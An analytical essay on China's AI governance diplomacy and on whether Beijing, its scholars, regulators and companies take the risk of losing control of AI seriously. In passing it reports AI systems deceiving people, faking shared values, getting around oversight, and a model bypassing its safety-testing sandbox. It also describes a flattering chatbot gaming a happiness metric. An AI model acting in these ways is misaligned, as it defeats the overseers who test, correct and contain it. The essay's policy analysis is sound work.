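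Wong has proposed several roles for Hong Kong. In 2024 he wanted the city to be a venue for talks and a "buffer zone" where American AI companies could do research in exchange for access to the nearby mainland market. In April 2026 he suggested that it mediate AI disputes and host UN bodies on AI. A month later, *Hong Kong is the hub for China’s AI IPOs* (Wong and Chan, 2026) called for an annual summit there on AI ethics and governance, with more voices from outside the great powers.

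Hong Kong's common-law courts and open internet make it a plausible place for academics and companies to meet. It is a less obvious choice for governments, because Wong's 2023 committee was supposed to meet on neutral ground and Hong Kong is part of China. Beijing and Washington have so far held their AI talks elsewhere, and OpenAI still doesn't offer ChatGPT in the city.

### Is Beijing only serving itself?

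Critics such as Audrye Wong see China's AI diplomacy as a way to pursue its own interests, and parts of the Initiative support their view. Its call to respect each country's "social systems" protects China's political censorship from outside complaint. Its support for equal rights to develop AI and its opposition to blocs amount to a case against American chip controls. The new organisation lets other governments make that case. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology.

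Roytburg argues that Xi's talk of human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power, and notes that it closely echoed speeches at the Security Council a day earlier. The echo is weaker evidence of opportunism than it looks, since almost the same phrase appeared in the Initiative three years before, though repeating a phrase is easy and doesn't show much about sincerity.

Chinese practice also departs from the Initiative. China opposes using AI to manipulate opinion abroad, yet exported Chinese models can spread official views, intentionally or not, as with the Ugandan chatbot that Wang cites. The Initiative provides no way to complain about such cases.

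Wong could accept most of this. He thinks China's leaders put the Party's survival first, and cooperation in a stag hunt doesn't require generous players. A government that wants to look responsible, weaken chip controls and avoid an accidental war still has a reason to take Washington's call when an AI system fails. American motives are also mixed if former officials value the talks as a way to learn about China's weaknesses.

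His argument is weaker against the objection that Beijing will sign only agreements that require it to give up nothing. An incident channel requires little of either side. Outside inspection of a Chinese model before release, or a delay in training one, would be a large concession, and Wong has not said what would induce either government to accept such terms or how the other would check compliance. Those are the important questions if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and his three rounds of proposals barely address them.

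## Does Beijing take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and what does Wong show?

In his June 2026 article on human extinction, Wong gives good reasons for Beijing to worry about losing control of AI, but little evidence that it does. He starts with a chatbot that learns to flatter its user and moves on to systems that could threaten humanity's survival. He adds that rivalry between great powers makes alignment failures more dangerous.

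### From a flattering chatbot to extinction

The chatbot example shows how a system can do harm that nobody intended, without malfunctioning. The designers can measure only signs of happiness, so the score can keep rising after the user has stopped benefiting. A more capable chatbot would make this worse by flattering more effectively.

The example doesn't show a loss of control, because the company can notice the flattery and retrain the chatbot or switch it off. People lose control only if a system pursues a goal beyond the conversation, has the means to act on it, and either hides what it is doing or resists correction. To cause extinction, the failure must also spread too far or too fast for people to recover. Wong's examples of autonomous weapons and attacks on transport systems suggest that people are giving AI more power to act, but they aren't evidence that AI systems resist correction.

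Wong bridges the gap with two points on which he thinks almost everyone agrees. The first is that an agent that threatens the survival of the species is undesirable, whatever one means by alignment. Nobody disputes this, but it has no bearing on how likely such an agent is. The second is that such agents "can and will happen" unless people ensure alignment or at least prevent "extreme cases of risky non-alignment". Read literally, this is almost circular, since it amounts to claiming that extreme failures will happen if nobody prevents them. It is a bold claim if he means it as a forecast, and he supports it only with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate.

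Wong could have cited better evidence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and others of AI systems that deceived people to reach an objective, pretended to share human values or got around oversight. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after Wong wrote, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. These cases support a step that Wong's argument skips, that AI systems sometimes evade the people supervising them, though evading supervision is still a long way from causing human extinction.

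Wong also argues that misalignment and geopolitical rivalry combine to create "sui generis" (unique) risks. He fears that governments will discover a dangerous flaw only when they use a system in a confrontation.

There is some support for the idea that rivalry makes AI less safe. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several people told Graylin that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). The claim is partly self-serving, since Chinese laboratories want more chips, but a laboratory short of computing power could plausibly cut tests before it cut training.

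"Sui generis" goes too far, though, because armed forces have long had to worry about accidents that look like attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union made the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to manage that danger, and participants in one Shanghai session treated it as a precedent for AI.

### What the Capitol Hill panel shows

Wong has two pieces of evidence about China's attitude. He argues that both governments have an interest in human survival, and he describes a Capitol Hill panel at which Senator Bernie Sanders questioned two Chinese scholars by video, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger also took part. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) dates the event to the evening of 29 April in Washington, already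 30 April in China. Wong praises the discussion but doesn't report what either Chinese scholar said.

Pekingnology published their answers in a transcript, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at everything) can be kept safe, or a practical method for keeping it safe. He thought people could lose control by handing decisions to AI, or by not noticing in time that they need to step in, which becomes harder as the systems get faster.

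Zeng also argued that provably safe AI may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's results on the limits of mathematics and computation. Those results rule out a general method that settles every case, but engineers can still prove specific properties of a particular system, so the results don't show that provably safe AI is impossible. His advice to make AI as safe as possible before going further is sound whether or not safety can be proven.

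Sanders asked Xue what China was doing about the risks. Xue described regulators who act quickly, fill the gaps later and work with companies. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gives a version of his answers in which regulators also avoid heavy punishment "when nudge may work". He listed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, the Interim Measures, and voluntary commitments by companies. None of the laws he named requires a company to test whether a model could escape human control. Zeng seemed aware of the problem. He told the panel that consensus was no longer enough and called for "concrete, implementable" action.

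Wong shows that Beijing has a reason to care about losing control of AI and that two prominent Chinese scholars do care, but neither point establishes that Beijing acts on the risk. A government can easily neglect a danger it has reason to fear, especially if it also fears falling behind. Washington has the same interest in survival, yet in September 2026 Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

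Wong never claims outright that Beijing acts on the risk. But a reader could wrongly assume that the two professors speak for the government. Asking whom people mean by "China", as Wong often does, is a good way to avoid that mistake.

### The scholars and their association

Concern among Chinese scientists extends well beyond the panel. In April 2026 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, met Western colleagues in London. They signed a statement warning that within a year non-state groups with limited skills could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua University's AIR. The statement concerns misuse, but Yao has also spoken of existential risks and predicted that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

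Zeng has also made his case in the official press. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries his interview with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. He said that superintelligence might be uncontrollable and that it would be "better to slow down a bit" to lay a foundation for safety.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives sensible reasons both to discount such statements and to take them seriously. Chinese experts rarely contradict Party guidelines, and some may talk about safety in order to look farsighted. But they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled, and many of them made their remarks in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to impress foreigners.

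How they spend their budgets is better evidence. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has produced little safety research.

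The experts don't agree either. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. In November, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, with Matt Sheehan, 2026) had found that people in China's technology and policy circles were mostly sceptical about a slowdown. In private conversations, though, some influential policy experts expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response.

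The worried scholars' main institutional success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose Chinese name puts development before safety. They launched it alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its leaders include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. They describe it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and Singer and colleagues find their claim of government support credible.

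CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it did not test frontier models itself, but some of its members did. They checked for problems ranging from content that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's founders seem sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the government probably backed them mainly to gain a voice in international discussions. If so, CnAISDA is good evidence of the scholars' views but weaker evidence of the leaders' views. It still matters that the leaders gave a platform to people who take loss of control seriously, because they could have sent diplomats with no interest in it.

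### What the leaders say

Six weeks after Wong's article, Xi Jinping called on countries at the Shanghai conference to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", including laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American group that campaigns about the dangers of superhuman AI, quotes him in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection also quotes China's UN ambassador, who told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

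MIRI chose statements that suggest Beijing is willing to cooperate, so the collection can't show how typical they are. Contributors to the Asia Society report differ on how important safety was in Xi's speech. Triolo calls the safety remarks "groundbreaking" and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke considers openness the speech's central theme and treats safety as one of its four points.

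China's leaders have also voiced concern about AI within the Party, where it is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than in a speech to foreign guests. Singer and Sheehan report that the Party's Central Committee called in July 2024 for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and that Xi later told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Wong reported that Xi also told China to secure a competitive edge in AI, apparently at the same session. This suggests that Xi sees no contradiction between worrying about AI and trying to get ahead in it.

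Some of Beijing's worry is about other countries' models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A government could respond to that worry by building its own AI faster.

The same month, officials reacted angrily when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called his essay "fearmongering", and *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls on China, and Zhuang argues that officials were mainly responding to the attack on China, not to the idea of restraint. That would explain why no Chinese ministry had objected when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said in June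 and July that safety might require a slowdown. But the lack of objection doesn't show that Beijing agreed, and *People's Daily* had printed Zeng's similar advice without Beijing acting on it.

### What the regulators do

China's regulators first put the risk of losing control of AI in writing in the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which the national cybersecurity standards committee (SAC/TC260) produced under the CAC's guidance. According to the framework, one cannot rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control.

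The CAC released a second version in September 2025. The drafters added the possibility that an AI's intelligence could leap suddenly before it began to gather resources and power, and they made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second version showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The concern about open models is notable because Chinese companies compete by releasing them.

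This evidence is much stronger than the Capitol Hill panel, and the second framework was almost nine months old when Wong's article appeared.

But the frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties. They also have a diplomatic purpose. The drafters wrote the first to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the CAC published both with English texts. In its statement on the second, the CAC said it hoped to advance cooperation through multilateral bodies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

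In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued more practical guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. This term could refer equally to an agent that deletes the wrong files or one that escapes its operators, so its inclusion is only partial evidence of concern about the most extreme case.

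Graylin came back from Shanghai with a more sceptical view of the regulators. He found that they focused mainly on information security and political content and paid little attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.) He expects proposals about loss of control to make little headway, and thinks cooperation against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks is more likely to succeed. If he is right, Wong's plan to counter malicious groups is more promising than the joint tests of power-seeking that Wong also proposes.

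Wong, Graylin and Triolo are all honorary fellows at the Asia Society centre that published these findings, so the findings hardly come from a hostile source. They rest on unnamed contacts at a single conference, but they fit what regulators did that month. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for AI models to deal with concerns such as data leaks and false output. Those problems are real, but they differ from the ones Zeng described to Sanders.

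### What the companies do

Sixteen Chinese AI companies made safety commitments around the turn of 2025, similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul the year before. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported that an updated text, presented at CnAISDA's Shanghai session in July 2025, added a commitment to guard against frontier risks. A state research academy promised to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

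Chinese AI companies have published few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one at or before launch. The figure is low partly because the count includes models released before the companies promised anything. Companies may also have tested in private, but outsiders can't check most of what they say about safety.

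Graylin reached a similar conclusion from his conversations. Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and they give little priority to loss of control. This makes the regulators' choices especially important, because a company that tests for whatever the government requires will test for loss of control if told to.

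### Tests before release

China's Interim Measures already require companies to undergo a security assessment before they launch some AI services. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests that Beijing would not have to start from scratch if a Chinese company built a model as dangerous as Anthropic's strongest. But the assessment is chiefly about content and doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

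China has people who could run harder tests. Triolo describes a growing network in which Shanghai builds much of the testing infrastructure while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He thinks foreign observers were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute. But he found little public evidence that the strongest evaluator, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has legal power to see Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

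The Chinese state has power over these companies. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Officials could use similar powers to demand safety tests, and the national AI law that the NDRC promised in November to speed up would be an obvious place to require them. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that China had made tests for loss of control a condition of releasing a frontier model. Beijing takes the risk seriously enough to plan for it, but apparently not yet enough to hold back a Chinese company's model.
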